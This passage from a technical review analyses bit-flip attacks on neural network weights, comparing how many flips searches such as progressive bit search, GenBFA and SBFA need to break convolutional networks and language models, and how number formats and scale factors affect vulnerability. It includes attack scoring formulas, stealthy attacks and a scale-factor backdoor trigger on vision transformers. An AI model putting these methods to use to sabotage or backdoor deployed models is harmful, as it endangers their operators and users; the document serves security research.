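Some of the spread comes from the sample of images that the search uses to compute its gradients. Park and colleagues ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of four ResNets with different samples of 64 images. For ResNet-20, the standard deviation was 15.4 flips, half the mean. On average, 26% of the runs had not reached the target after 50 flips. They then replaced the real images with artificial ones generated from the averages stored in the network's batch normalisation layers, and kept generating new sets until one worked well. This halved the average number of flips on CIFAR-10. The networks were the same, so the drop came from giving the search better data.

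The number of flips needed also varies between training runs of the same network. Hector and colleagues trained ResNet-20 five times with the same settings but different random starting weights, then attacked each copy five times. One copy needed 7 flips on average and another needed 27. The five copies of VGG-11 needed between 43 and 113. A similar gap between one transformer and one convolutional network might therefore not be due to architecture.

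The choice of failure threshold can change the comparison even more. Averaged over the five copies, VGG-11 took 73 flips to fall below 11% accuracy and ResNet-20 took 19, which makes VGG-11 look almost four times as robust. But VGG-11 took only 3.4 flips to fall below 75%, and ResNet-20 took 2.8. Most of the flips, and most of the variation, come from driving an already useless network down to the level of guessing. Hector and colleagues recommend that researchers either fix the number of flips an attacker may make or report several thresholds. This seems right for measuring what a defender cares about.

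Hector and colleagues also found that one unusual network had distorted a published result. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) gave two average flip counts for the same VGG-11, 56.6 and 16.4. Hector's team reran the code and got about 56. The copy released by the original researchers needed only 10 flips, but in each of its layers one weight was close to 3 in size and all the others were close to zero. Quantisation limits the error from a flip only to about the size of the largest weight, which sets the scale factor, so flipping the top bit of any of the tiny weights produced an error of about 3.

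The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, did not affect the number of flips needed to break ResNet-20. In a small network made only of fully connected layers (plain weight matrices, with no sliding filters), lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the number needed by about 45. At the lower rate, every flip the search chose was in the last layer.

That led Hector and colleagues to ask whether the search was missing something. They added a convolutional layer before the fully connected ones, and progressive bit search again chose bits almost entirely from the last layer, where the gradients were steepest. When they restricted the search to the new first layer, the attack needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20%. Each flip in the first layer had looked less promising by itself, but the errors built up through the network. The same restriction made the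 attack less effective on the version without the convolutional layer.

So the standard search can make a network look much more robust than it is. It did so on Hector and colleagues' small network, whose design is unlike the ResNets for which Rakin and colleagues developed the search. A vision transformer is partly similar to that small network, with a convolution that reads the image patches and mostly fully connected layers after it. But it also has attention, normalisation and residual connections, which the small network lacked, so the search may behave differently there. In any case, the number of flips needed to break convolutional networks has kept falling, and *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* later ruined a ResNet-50 with two.

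## Finding the most damaging bits in a language model

The simplest way to compare the two kinds of network would be to run progressive bit search on both. Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?* They tried two attacks built for vision networks on language models: the bit-flip attack and one that plants a hidden backdoor. According to Guo and colleagues, the bit-flip attack could flip only the sign bit of each floating-point weight, and the models tolerated it fairly well. Guo and colleagues cite one result from the paper, in which Qwen-1.8B, a small Alibaba language model stored in FP32, still labelled 94% of film-review sentences correctly as positive or negative (a test called SST-2) after 500 flips.

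Qwen may have survived because transformers are more robust than ResNets, which a dozen or so flips can break, or because the search chose the wrong weights and could do little to them by flipping signs. A sign flip changes a weight $w$ by only $2|w|$, and most trained weights are close to zero. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.01 changes it by 0.02, whereas flipping one of the lower exponent bits multiplies it by 16, a change of 0.15, and the new value of 0.16 may still be quite ordinary for the layer. Sign flips can still do great harm on the right weights, since *Maximal Brain Damage* ruined its ResNet-50 with two of them.

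Guo and colleagues also tested two versions of progressive bit search without the sign-bit restriction on the same model and task. The first could flip any bit. It cut accuracy to 73% with four flips, then crashed because it had pushed weights so close to the limits of FP32 that it could no longer compute the loss. The second could make only flips that kept a weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. It cut accuracy to 1% with 13 flips.

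Guo and colleagues count the crashed run as a failed attack, which is fair if the attacker wants to stay hidden. But an attacker who only wants the model to stop working might well count it as a success.

### From thousands of candidates to three

Das and colleagues designed GenBFA because they thought the older search, which recomputes the gradients after every flip, would run out of memory on large language models. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing the gradients of an eight-billion-weight model on 16 long texts at once takes about 68 gigabytes: 16 for the weights, 32 for the gradients and 20 for intermediate results. Guo and colleagues processed one example at a time and computed the gradients of a 14-billion-weight model in 67 seconds on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes, so gradient search on a language model is demanding but feasible.

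Unlike progressive bit search, GenBFA starts with far more weights than it needs and discards most of them. It first scores every weight by combining the weight's size with its gradient. The gradient is unreliable for large changes and can underestimate the importance of large weights, so the size term keeps those weights among the candidates.

GenBFA then ranks the layers by how much the loss rises when it flips the top-scoring weights in each. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, this left 5,872 candidates out of eight billion weights, but there are still about 34 billion ways to choose three of those candidates.

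The last stage is an evolutionary search, modelled on natural selection. It keeps a pool of candidate sets of weights, alters and combines them to make new ones, and favours those that do the most damage with the fewest flips. By the end, the set had shrunk from 5,872 weights to three.

Flipping one bit in each of the three disabled the INT8 version of the model. In tests by Das and colleagues, its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 67.3% to 0%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a factor of about 100,000.

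In principle, an evolutionary search can find bits that do little harm separately but a lot together, which progressive bit search can miss. GenBFA may not need the gradient, however, because the search picked the same bits when Das and colleagues ranked weights by size alone.

### Did older methods need ten million times as many flips?

Das and colleagues also claim that an older method needs about ten million times as many flips as GenBFA. If so, language models would be extremely robust to every attack except the newest, and the old belief would have been reasonable at the time.

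The paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, the older method has to flip about 0.1% of the model's bits, which would be 64 million flips, but in the table it needs 960 million, or 1.5% of the bits. The table's figure is 320 million times the three flips GenBFA needs. The text and the table also differ on BitNet, another model attacked in the paper.

Both figures seem too high to reflect what a targeted search can do. Even the lower one is about three times the rate of random flips that wrecked OPT-125M in the worst trial of the *Rotated Robustness* test. OPT-125M is a much smaller model, but a targeted search that needs a higher rate of flips than random flipping did there is probably not working properly. The older method in the comparison comes from *Forget and Rewire*, where it needed fewer than 20 flips on average to damage each of the small vision transformers.

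Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison because they ran progressive bit search themselves on two of the models that GenBFA had attacked. The table gives the number of flips and the remaining accuracy.

| Search | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | Phi-3-mini, MMLU | Phi-3-mini, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBFA, as originally reported | 3 flips, 0% | – | 4 flips, 0% | – |
| Progressive bit search, any bit | 3 flips, 0% | 2 flips, 88% | 2 flips, 23% | 2 flips, 0% |
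| Progressive bit search, within the layer's range | 7 flips, 7% | 31 flips, 0% | 2 flips, 23% | 1 flip, 0% |
| SBFA | 1 flip, 0% | 1 flip, 0% | 1 flip, 0% | 1 flip, 0% |

On Llama 3 and MMLU, the 2019 method needed three flips, as many as GenBFA. On Phi-3-mini, it lowered accuracy below chance with two flips, while GenBFA used four to reach zero. The one clear failure, at 88%, was probably another run that ended in a numerical error.

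The comparison is slightly uneven. Guo and colleagues could also flip the few values that an INT8 model keeps in 16 bits, and they report the best of three runs. It is also unclear whether they attacked Llama 3 or the slightly later Llama 3.1, because the table and its caption give different names. None of these differences could hide a factor of ten million. The abstract of the 2025 journal version criticises older methods for the computation and memory they use and doesn't mention flip counts.

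### One flip

The last row of the table shows Guo and colleagues' own method, SBFA ("Sneaky Bit-Flip Attack"). It is "sneaky" because each changed weight must stay within the range of its layer, so nobody can spot it by looking for abnormal values. This rule also helps the search by keeping the attacker away from the enormous weights that crash the model.

SBFA gives each weight a score that multiplies its gradient by the largest change a single permitted flip can make to it:

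$$\text{ImpactScore}(w) = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \cdot \max_{b}\,|\Delta w_b|$$

Here $\Delta w_b$ is the change from flipping bit $b$, and the maximum covers only flips that leave the weight within its layer's range. For example, an FP16 weight of 0.5 might be in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. Flipping its top exponent bit would make it 32,768, which is outside that range. Flipping its last fraction bit would make it 0.500488, which is allowed but barely changes the weight. The best permitted flip is the sign bit, which changes the weight by 1. If the gradient is 0.03, the weight's score is 0.03.

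This is almost the same estimate that progressive bit search uses, but SBFA takes its absolute value and so also considers flips estimated to lower the loss. That makes sense for large weight changes, where the sign of a gradient-based estimate may well be wrong.

The more important difference is probably that, after the ranking, SBFA tries the 100 best candidates in the whole model instead of one bit per layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the critical bits are in one component of one layer, so a search limited to one trial per layer would test very few of them. When Guo and colleagues excluded that component, SBFA still found 18 critical bits elsewhere.

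SBFA avoids scoring billions of weights by limiting how high each one could score. No permitted flip can change a weight by more than the difference between the smallest and largest weights in its layer, so the search goes through each layer from the largest gradient to the smallest. Suppose the weights run from −1 to 1, so that no change can exceed 2, and the hundredth-best score so far is 0.06. A weight with a gradient of 0.02 can then score at most 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. The search can skip that weight and the rest of the layer, where gradients are even smaller, without losing any candidate that belongs on the list.

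Because of the skipping, ranking takes little of the total time. On the largest model, Qwen3-14B, the whole attack took 18 minutes, including 13 to try out the 100 candidates. The attack took 12 minutes on a model with about an eighth as many weights, so the extra size added only six minutes.

Guo and colleagues attacked seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. In BF16, flipping a single bit reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on both MMLU and SST-2. When the attack was limited to the 8-bit weights of the quantised versions, one flip still pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases.

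### How far to trust the one-flip result

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on only 100 questions per test. They also used test questions to pick the most damaging of the 100 candidates, repeated the procedure with three random seeds, and reported the best outcome for the attacker. Choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates the attack's measured effect.

It can't exaggerate the damage by much, though, so the collapses to zero are real. If a flip left a model with 10% accuracy, the chance of the model getting all 100 questions wrong would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Even over 300 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one such result would be less than 1%.

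Taking the best of three runs is also reasonable for testing whether a damaging bit exists, since an attacker could do the same. Comparing that result with Rakin and colleagues' median of five runs, or Park and colleagues' mean of 50, is less reasonable. Some of the gap between one flip for a language model and a dozen for a ResNet comes from how each team summarised its runs.

Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a model that scores 0% isn't choosing options at random. Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the output matches the reference exactly, so a model that produces gibberish scores zero even if it still assigns the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. A convolutional classifier always outputs one of its classes, so even a ruined one usually scores about the guessing rate. A below-chance score therefore doesn't mean that the language model is more thoroughly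 broken than the ResNet.

Some of the damaged models may have kept a little ability. Guo and colleagues found their flips using MMLU, then tried them on other tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both fell to 0% on SST-2 and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama fell from 79% to 32% and Qwen from 83% to 41%, both still above guessing. Researchers usually score ARC-Easy by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so gibberish in the output does not lower the score.

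The counts of critical bits also need careful interpretation. In BF16 on MMLU, SBFA found 53 critical bits in the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3, 15 in the 4-billion, 38 in the 8-billion and 40 in the 14-billion. Guo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability doesn't simply follow size, and these figures show no sign that larger models are safer. But SBFA tries only 100 candidates, so a count of 40 means that 40 of those 100 were critical, and the model could contain thousands more. A score near 25% on 100 questions also has a random error of about four percentage points, so some bits close to the threshold could fall on either side of it.

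The attacker's goal matters as well. *SilentStriker* describes a search that tries to destroy accuracy while keeping the output natural, so that users don't notice. It used 50 flips to push accuracy below 10% on the INT8 version of QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, whereas SBFA used a single flip on a 14-billion-weight model. This difference isn't good evidence that larger models are more robust, because the extra flips may be due entirely to the requirement that the text stay readable.

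### Searching without gradients

*Invisible Hands* drops the gradient altogether. It runs some public text through a copy of the model and looks for the layer where the spread of the values changes most between input and output. Within that layer, it scores each weight by

$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert A_j \rVert_2$$

where $A_j$ is the list of values that reach the weight over the whole text. The score measures how much the weight normally contributes to its sum. The attacker then flips the top bit of each of the best few candidates in turn and keeps the flip that does the most damage.

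The method broke 4-bit models with 1 to 24 bit flips and 8-bit models with at most 16. It chose nearly the same weights with each of four public data sets, so the weak spots seem to depend on the model rather than the task. The researchers estimate that it needs about half the memory of a gradient search.

In 8-bit storage, however, flipping the top bit moves a large weight no further than a small one. The flip turns 127 into −1, which nearly removes the largest weight in the layer, and turns 0 into −128, which creates a new weight of about that size. A ranking that favours large weights helps identify important weights to remove, but it may miss small weights that would do more harm if they suddenly became large.

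The highest count, 24 flips for the 4-bit version of Mistral-7B (an open model from the French company Mistral), is probably due more to the search than to the model's robustness. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) found dozens of bits that could each ruin an earlier release of the same model, stored differently, on their own.

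The same doubt applies to a defence that *Invisible Hands* proposes. The researchers twice protected the weights that their search had found in Mistral-7B and ran the search again. The number of flips needed rose each time, but this only shows that the search had run out of its best candidates. Another search might have found alternatives straight away, since SBFA found critical bits in Llama 3.1 even when the model's most vulnerable component was off limits. In the *DeepHammer* experiment on a convolutional network, ten rounds of such protection achieved almost nothing.

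### Five searches on the same three models

Wang and colleagues directly compared five methods for selecting bits to flip. They took each method's top 64 candidates in three language models and flipped each bit on its own, restoring the model after every flip. Two of the methods come from *Maximal Brain Damage* and need no real text. One, DNL, selects bits by the size of the weights, and its variant also uses random inputs. The other three come from *Invisible Hands*, GenBFA and progressive bit search.

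The first number in each cell below is how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to 100 or more (the intact models had perplexities between 8 and 14). The second is how many lowered the model's accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions by at least a tenth of its original value.

| Selector | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| DNL variant | 8 / 12 | 7 / 13 | 0 / 0 |
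| *Invisible Hands* | 2 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| GenBFA | 64 / 64 | 62 / 63 | 0 / 0 |
| Progressive bit search | 2 / 4 | 37 / 45 | 4 / 5 |

GenBFA's selector did best by far on Llama-2 and Mistral, where nearly every bit it chose was damaging, but it found no damaging bits in Gemma. Only progressive bit search, which is five years older, found any in that model.

The ranking of the models also depends on the selector. Progressive bit search makes Llama-2 look far more robust to single flips than Mistral, with two bits in the first column against Mistral's 37, but GenBFA's selector shows almost no difference between them. Both are transformers of about the same size, tested on the same questions in the same format. If the choice of selector can create or remove such a large difference between them, it could do the same between a transformer and a convolutional network.

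The test put some selectors at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues adapted them all to single flips, but most were designed to choose bits that do damage together. This probably hurts progressive bit search most, since it normally picks each flip for a network that earlier flips have already damaged. The two DNL selectors were applied only to the first five blocks of each model, and *Invisible Hands* to a single block. DNL was also designed around sign flips. Choosing the largest weights works better in floating point than in the 8-bit format used here, because a floating-point sign flip changes a large weight more than a small one. The low scores in the table are therefore weak evidence against these methods in the settings they were built for.

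Accuracy itself can mislead in this experiment. Wang and colleagues report the relative drop,

$$\text{RAD} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the flip}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

and sort the results into drops of less than 0.1, 0.1 to 0.5, and 0.5 or more. By that measure, 62 of GenBFA's 64 bits cost Mistral at least half its accuracy, but only one did so for Llama-2. Llama-2 seems to have got off lightly. But it scored just 47.1% to begin with, so falling all the way to guessing gives a drop of 1 − 25/47.1, or 0.47. Mistral started at 64.1%, where the same fall gives 0.61. Perplexity has no such floor, and it rose to at least 1,000 for 61 of the 64 flips in Llama-2, compared with 48 in Mistral.

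The floor comes from how answers are scored. For 60 of the GenBFA flips in Llama-2, at least 90% of the model's top outputs were not one of the letters A to D. Guo and colleagues' exact matching would have put accuracy at 10% or lower, a relative drop of at least 0.79. The reported drops are smaller, so the scoring must have compared only the four permitted letters. The same damaged model could therefore score close to 25% with one paper's scoring method and close to 0% with another's.

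Wang and colleagues' other experiment used open-ended questions, so accuracy had no floor set by guessing among options. They took vision-language models, which combine a language model with a component that reads images, and flipped the bits at the positions they had found in the original language model. In the models built on Llama-2, flipping all 64 of GenBFA's bits now reduced accuracy by at least half.

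This experiment also tests what *Invisible Hands* largely assumes, that an attacker can find the bits in a public model and use them against a version with different weights. *Invisible Hands* mainly varies the test questions. Wang and colleagues transferred the bit positions, without searching again, to models whose weights may differ after further training, and many of the positions still worked.

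The damaged language models often behaved like the damaged convolutional networks in *DeepHammer*, which gave nearly every image the same label. With 53 of the 64 GenBFA flips, Llama-2 gave the same output to more than half of the questions, most often a line break. With 18 of the flips from progressive bit search, it also gave one output to more than half of the questions, but that output was usually the letter A, which looks more like an answer.

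Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the three models, was damaged least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were more robust. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to differences in outlier activations. A team using only GenBFA's selector would have found 64 harmless flips and might reasonably have called Gemma robust, but progressive bit search found three bits that could each raise its perplexity above 1,000. Hong and colleagues could avoid missing damaging bits in their small digit networks by flipping every bit, but Gemma has some 16 billion weight bits in INT8, and the five selectors together tried at most 320.

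## How the number format changes the answer

Rakin and colleagues ruined ResNet-18 with one flip when its weights were in FP32, but needed a median of 13 flips when they were in INT8. Few papers report a gap this large between two architectures. If one team attacks a transformer in BF16 and another attacks a convolutional network in INT8, the formats alone could explain the difference in their flip counts.

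Researchers mostly agree that floating-point models are more vulnerable to bit flips than INT8 models. *BitHydra* (2025), which presents an attack that makes language models more expensive to run, calls floating-point models trivially easy to attack and concentrates on INT8 as the harder problem. In *TFL*, Guo and colleagues also write that attacking INT8 usually takes more flips. The difference follows from the arithmetic, but the arithmetic also suggests that how weights share scale factors can matter more than how many bits each weight has.

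### Floating point

In the earlier FP16 example, flipping the top exponent bit turned 0.5 into 32,768. The format's five exponent bits hold a number $e$ from 0 to 31, and the weight is the fraction times $2^{e-15}$. For 0.5, $e$ is 14, and the flip adds 16, which makes it 30.

Nearly all trained weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude, and flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight in FP16 multiplies it by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. BF16 has eight exponent bits, like FP32, so the same flip multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 in FP16 and 3.4 × 10³⁶ in BF16.

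*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested single bit flips in the calculation results, not the stored weights, of language models running in FP16. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Microsoft's Phi scored 62.8% when the flip hit the top exponent bit and between 80.5% and 92.9% when it hit any other bit. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so with the top exponent bit flipped, Phi did roughly as well as a model that always answers yes. The paper also finds BF16 more vulnerable than FP16 and attributes this to BF16's larger exponent.

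Random flips are dangerous in BF16 because one bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit, so ten random flips will hit at least one about 48% of the time. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In BF16, ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers in these models.

INT8 removed nearly all the danger from random flips but very little of the danger from flips chosen by gradient. In INT8, 300 random flips moved the robot's intended action by only about 0.004, while three chosen flips moved it by 0.828, about the full scale. A single chosen flip in the small part of the network that outputs the movement was enough to make the robot fail its tasks.

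### Integers and shared scales

In INT8, the worst bit flip changes a weight by 128 steps, for example from 5 to −123. The largest weight in the layer is 127 steps, so the change is about 1.01 times that size.

With four bits, the integers run from −8 to 7, one step is a seventh of the largest weight, and the top bit is worth eight steps. The jump is now 8/7, or 1.14, times the largest weight. For $b$ bits, the ratio is

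$$\frac{|\Delta w|_{\max}}{|w|_{\max}} = \frac{2^{b-1}}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Storing weights in four bits instead of eight makes the largest change a single flip can cause to a weight only 13% larger. This fits Rakin and colleagues' finding that storing ResNets in eight, six or four bits made no consistent difference to the number of flips an attack needed.

On average, a random bit flip changes a four-bit weight more than an INT8 weight, relative to the largest weight. In INT8, the eight bits are worth 255 steps in total, so a flip moves a weight by about 32 steps on average, or a quarter of the largest weight. In four bits, the average is 3.75 steps, or 54% of the largest weight.

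*BitFlipScope* (2025), which presents a method for finding flipped bits in a damaged language model, argues that quantisation amplifies a flip because each weight has fewer bits, whereas Das and colleagues argue that a flip does less damage as precision falls. These figures support each claim for a different change in precision. Going from floating point to integers makes a flip less damaging, as Das and colleagues argue, so *BitFlipScope* is wrong about the 8-bit model it tests if the alternative is BF16. Going from eight bits to four makes a random flip more damaging, as *BitFlipScope* argues, but the worst flip stays about the same size. That increase is cancelled out if memory faults occur at a fixed rate per bit, because a 4-bit model has half as many bits to hit.

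The number of weights that share a scale can greatly change the size of the worst flip. The INT8 scheme in *BitHydra* uses one scale for a whole layer, so a single outlier makes every top-bit flip in that layer large, as in the unusual VGG-11 that Hector and colleagues found. If a layer's ordinary weights are about 0.02 in size and the outlier is 1.0, a top-bit flip changes any weight by about 1.0, or fifty times the size of an ordinary weight.

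Suppose the same layer uses 4-bit integers, with a separate scale for every 64 weights. The largest weight in most groups will be about 0.05, so flipping the top bit there changes a weight by 0.057. That is nearly 18 times less than in the 8-bit version, even though each weight has half as many bits. Only in the group that contains the outlier can a flip still change a weight by about 1.

### NF4 and ternary weights

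NF4 normally stores weights in groups of 64. Each 4-bit code picks one of 16 fixed levels between −1 and 1, and the network multiplies that level by the largest absolute weight in the group. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

Flipping the top bit of an NF4 code moves the weight eight places along the list of levels. A weight at 0 moves to 1, which makes it as large as the largest in its group, and a weight at −1 moves to about 0.08. Across all 16 codes, the weight changes by 0.73 to 1.08 times the group's largest weight, about the same as for an ordinary 4-bit integer. If NF4 is more robust than INT8, the reason could be its small groups but is probably not its uneven levels.

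BitNet, a family of language models trained with ternary weights (−1, 0 and 1), multiplies each matrix by the average absolute value of its original weights. All the non-zero weights in a matrix then have the same absolute value, so a flip can't make a small weight as large as an outlier. A flip usually changes a weight by one or two units, depending on how the software packs the three values into bits.

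Suppose a ternary model computes a sum over 1,536 inputs and a third of the weights are zero. By the same rough estimate as for ResNet-20's filters, the other 1,024 products add up to about 32 times the size of one, so a flip shifts the sum by 3% or 6%. In the INT8 layer with the outlier, a flip would shift a sum of this length by more than the sum's usual size. This is a good reason to expect ternary models to tolerate flips better, unless the flipped weight multiplies an unusually large input.

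### GenBFA's counts by format

Das and colleagues ran GenBFA on models in three number formats. The table shows how many bit flips reduced each model's benchmark scores to zero.

| Model | Weights | INT8 | NF4 | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 8.03 billion | 3 | 28 | – |
| LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.57 billion | 15 | 53 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.82 billion | 4 | 9 | – |
| BitNet-large | 729 million | – | – | 45,811 |

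LLaVA is a vision-language model, and the other three handle only text. For each model that appears in both formats, the attack needed about two to nine times as many bit flips in NF4 as in INT8.

Those factors are no larger than the differences between attacks on a single format. For an INT8 Llama model with eight billion weights, Guo and colleagues needed one flip and GenBFA needed three. On the slightly later Llama 3.1, *SilentStriker* needed about 20 for a sharp drop on arithmetic problems, because it also had to keep the text natural. *Invisible Hands* broke some 4-bit models with a single flip.

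Das and colleagues give implausibly high flip counts for the older method, and those counts would even reverse the order, making NF4 the weaker format. On LLaMA3, the older method needed 960 million flips in INT8 and 340 million in NF4. The pattern was similar in LLaVA and Phi-3.

BitNet's 45,811 is so much higher that the choice of search probably doesn't explain all of it. The figure fits the arithmetic for ternary weights, but the models differ in several ways besides format. BitNet-large has less than a tenth as many weights as LLaMA3, and its developers trained it with ternary weights from the start. Das and colleagues had no INT8 version of BitNet-large for comparison.

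The model also scored only 22.1% on MMLU before the attack, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its fall to 0% can't show that it lost knowledge the test measures. The fall probably means its output stopped containing valid answers. The rise in its perplexity from 17 to about 55,000 is much better evidence that the attack broke it.

The paper's flip rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴% is also wrong for a ternary model of this size. Flipping 45,811 of 729 million weights affects 0.006% of the weights, or 0.003% of the bits if each weight takes two bits. Counting 16 bits per weight gives a rate closer to the printed one. Research code often keeps ternary weights in a 16-bit format, so the paper's count may include bits that a model stored at two bits per weight would not have.

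GenBFA makes all its flips in one layer, which is a sensible shortcut when one layer is much more sensitive than the rest. Das and colleagues found fewer sensitive layers in BitNet than in their other models, so an attack spread over several layers might have needed fewer flips. GenBFA's flip count is good evidence that BitNet withstands this attack, but the minimum number needed to break the model could be far lower.

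### What INT8 leaves in floating point

Guo and colleagues compared BF16 and INT8 versions of the same seven language models, so size and training did not differ between the formats. They quantised the models with bitsandbytes, a widely used library that leaves small one-dimensional tensors, such as biases and normalisation weights, in 16-bit floating point. They ran SBFA on each INT8 model twice, first limiting it to the 8-bit weights and then letting it attack any tensor.

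In BF16, one flip was enough in all 14 cases (seven models on two tests). When the attack could reach only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11. In the other three, Qwen3-4B took three flips on the film-review test, and Gemma3-12B took five on MMLU and seven on the film reviews, where it still scored 43%, barely below chance. When the attack could also reach the tensors left in floating point, one flip was again enough in all 14.

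The number of critical bits fell more than the success rate did. Each cell below gives the number of critical bits SBFA found among the 100 candidates it tried, first on MMLU and then on the film reviews.

| Model | BF16 | INT8, 8-bit weights only | INT8, all tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 | 62 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 / 15 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 15 |
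| Qwen3-8B | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 | 4 / 13 |

Quantisation removed many critical bits. In Gemma, the number of critical bits counted across all tensors is almost the same as in BF16, but the count in the 8-bit weights is zero. Most of Gemma's critical bits are therefore probably in the tensors that quantisation does not change.

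The exact counts are less reliable. It is odd that six models have exactly two critical 8-bit weights on MMLU. In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues report 39 critical bits on MMLU for an INT8 Llama with all tensors available, while this table lists 4. They may have attacked a different version of Llama in each case, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into differences between models.

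The tensors in floating point take up very little memory. Llama 3.1 8B has about 266,000 normalisation weights, or 0.003% of the model. A random flip will almost never hit them, but an attacker who chooses the bits can target them directly. Guo and colleagues consider the test that includes all tensors more realistic, which seems right, since a deployed model has to keep the floating-point tensors in memory too.

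Convolutional networks have a similar gap. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) tested small networks with 8-bit integer weights but 32-bit biases and some other 32-bit values. Biases need the wider format because each is added to a sum of many products of 8-bit numbers. For a filter that adds 4,608 products, that sum can reach at most about 75 million, but flipping the top bit of a 32-bit bias changes it by about 2.1 billion. The network then clips the result to fit in eight bits, so one flip fills the filter's entire output grid with the same extreme value.

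Abumandour flipped random bits within these 32-bit values. The median number of flips needed to reduce a network to guessing was 7 for ResNet-8, 10 for a small speech-recognition network, 14 for DenseNet121 and 32 for MobileNetV1. ResNet-50 was not reduced to guessing within a practical number of flips, though a median of 21 lowered its accuracy by a tenth.

In the same thesis, Abumandour tried the attack on a quantised version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After 20 random flips in its higher-precision values, GPT-2 produced meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials. If a single flip caused each failure, each flip had about a 5% chance of causing one. On the same assumption, DenseNet121's median of 14 flips also implies about a 5% chance per flip. Abumandour judged GPT-2's failures by reading its output, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the transformer was more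 robust.

### Flipping a scale factor

A scale factor is an even better target than a bias, because a single flip changes every weight or output that shares it. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, studied such flips in convolutional networks. After an 8-bit layer adds up its products, the network divides the sums by a scale factor to fit them back into eight bits. In their example, the factor is 134, or 10000110 in binary. Flipping the top bit leaves 00000110, or 6. The outputs are then about 22 times too large, and the network clips most of them to the largest or smallest value it can store.

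Gongye and Fei flipped the top bit of each layer's scale factor in an 8-bit ResNet-18, one layer at a time. More than half of the flips reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy to the level of random guessing. In ResNet-50, 35% did. Layers near the input were more sensitive. Rakin and colleagues needed a median of 13 flips when they attacked only the weights of ResNet-18, whereas attacking a scale factor can take one flip and almost no search.

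Scale factors make little difference to how much damage random faults do in these networks. ResNet-18 has 17 scale factors and 93 million weight bits, so a random flip has almost no chance of hitting the top bit of a scale factor.

Scales are much more common in a language model whose weights are quantized in small groups. Many NF4 models store an FP32 scale for each block of 64 weights. The weights take 256 bits and the scale takes 32, so one bit in every 288 is the top exponent bit of a scale. Flipping it multiplies all 64 weights by $2^{128}$, which should do at least as much damage as the same flip in a BF16 weight. Some versions also compress the scales, which makes these bits far rarer. GenBFA flipped bits in the weights, so an attacker who targeted the scales may need far fewer than the 28 flips it used on LLaMA3 in NF4.

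Small groups limit how many weights one flip can change. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) measured the share of weights changed by a single flip under several storage schemes, and it was below 0.001% for both BF16 and AWQ, a popular 4-bit method. But changing one BF16 weight can break a model, so a small share doesn't make a flip harmless. Smaller groups also give an attacker more scales to hit, and nobody seems to have measured whether this outweighs the benefit of changing fewer weights per flip.

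In *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked the scale factors of vision transformers to plant a hidden trigger. The damaged model misclassifies images that contain the trigger but is supposed to work normally on others. They tested the attack on five vision transformers at two levels of quantisation. With 50 flips, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time on every model, and the attack needed 8 to 20 times fewer flips than the best earlier one.

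The 50 flips can't be compared with the ResNet counts, because this attack had to keep the model accurate on ordinary images, which is harder than breaking it. The improvement over earlier attacks does show that scale factors are a weak point in transformers as well as in convolutional networks. If one flip can reduce a ResNet-18 to guessing, the same kind of flip might do so to a vision transformer, but this experiment didn't test this.

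### Single flips in .gguf files

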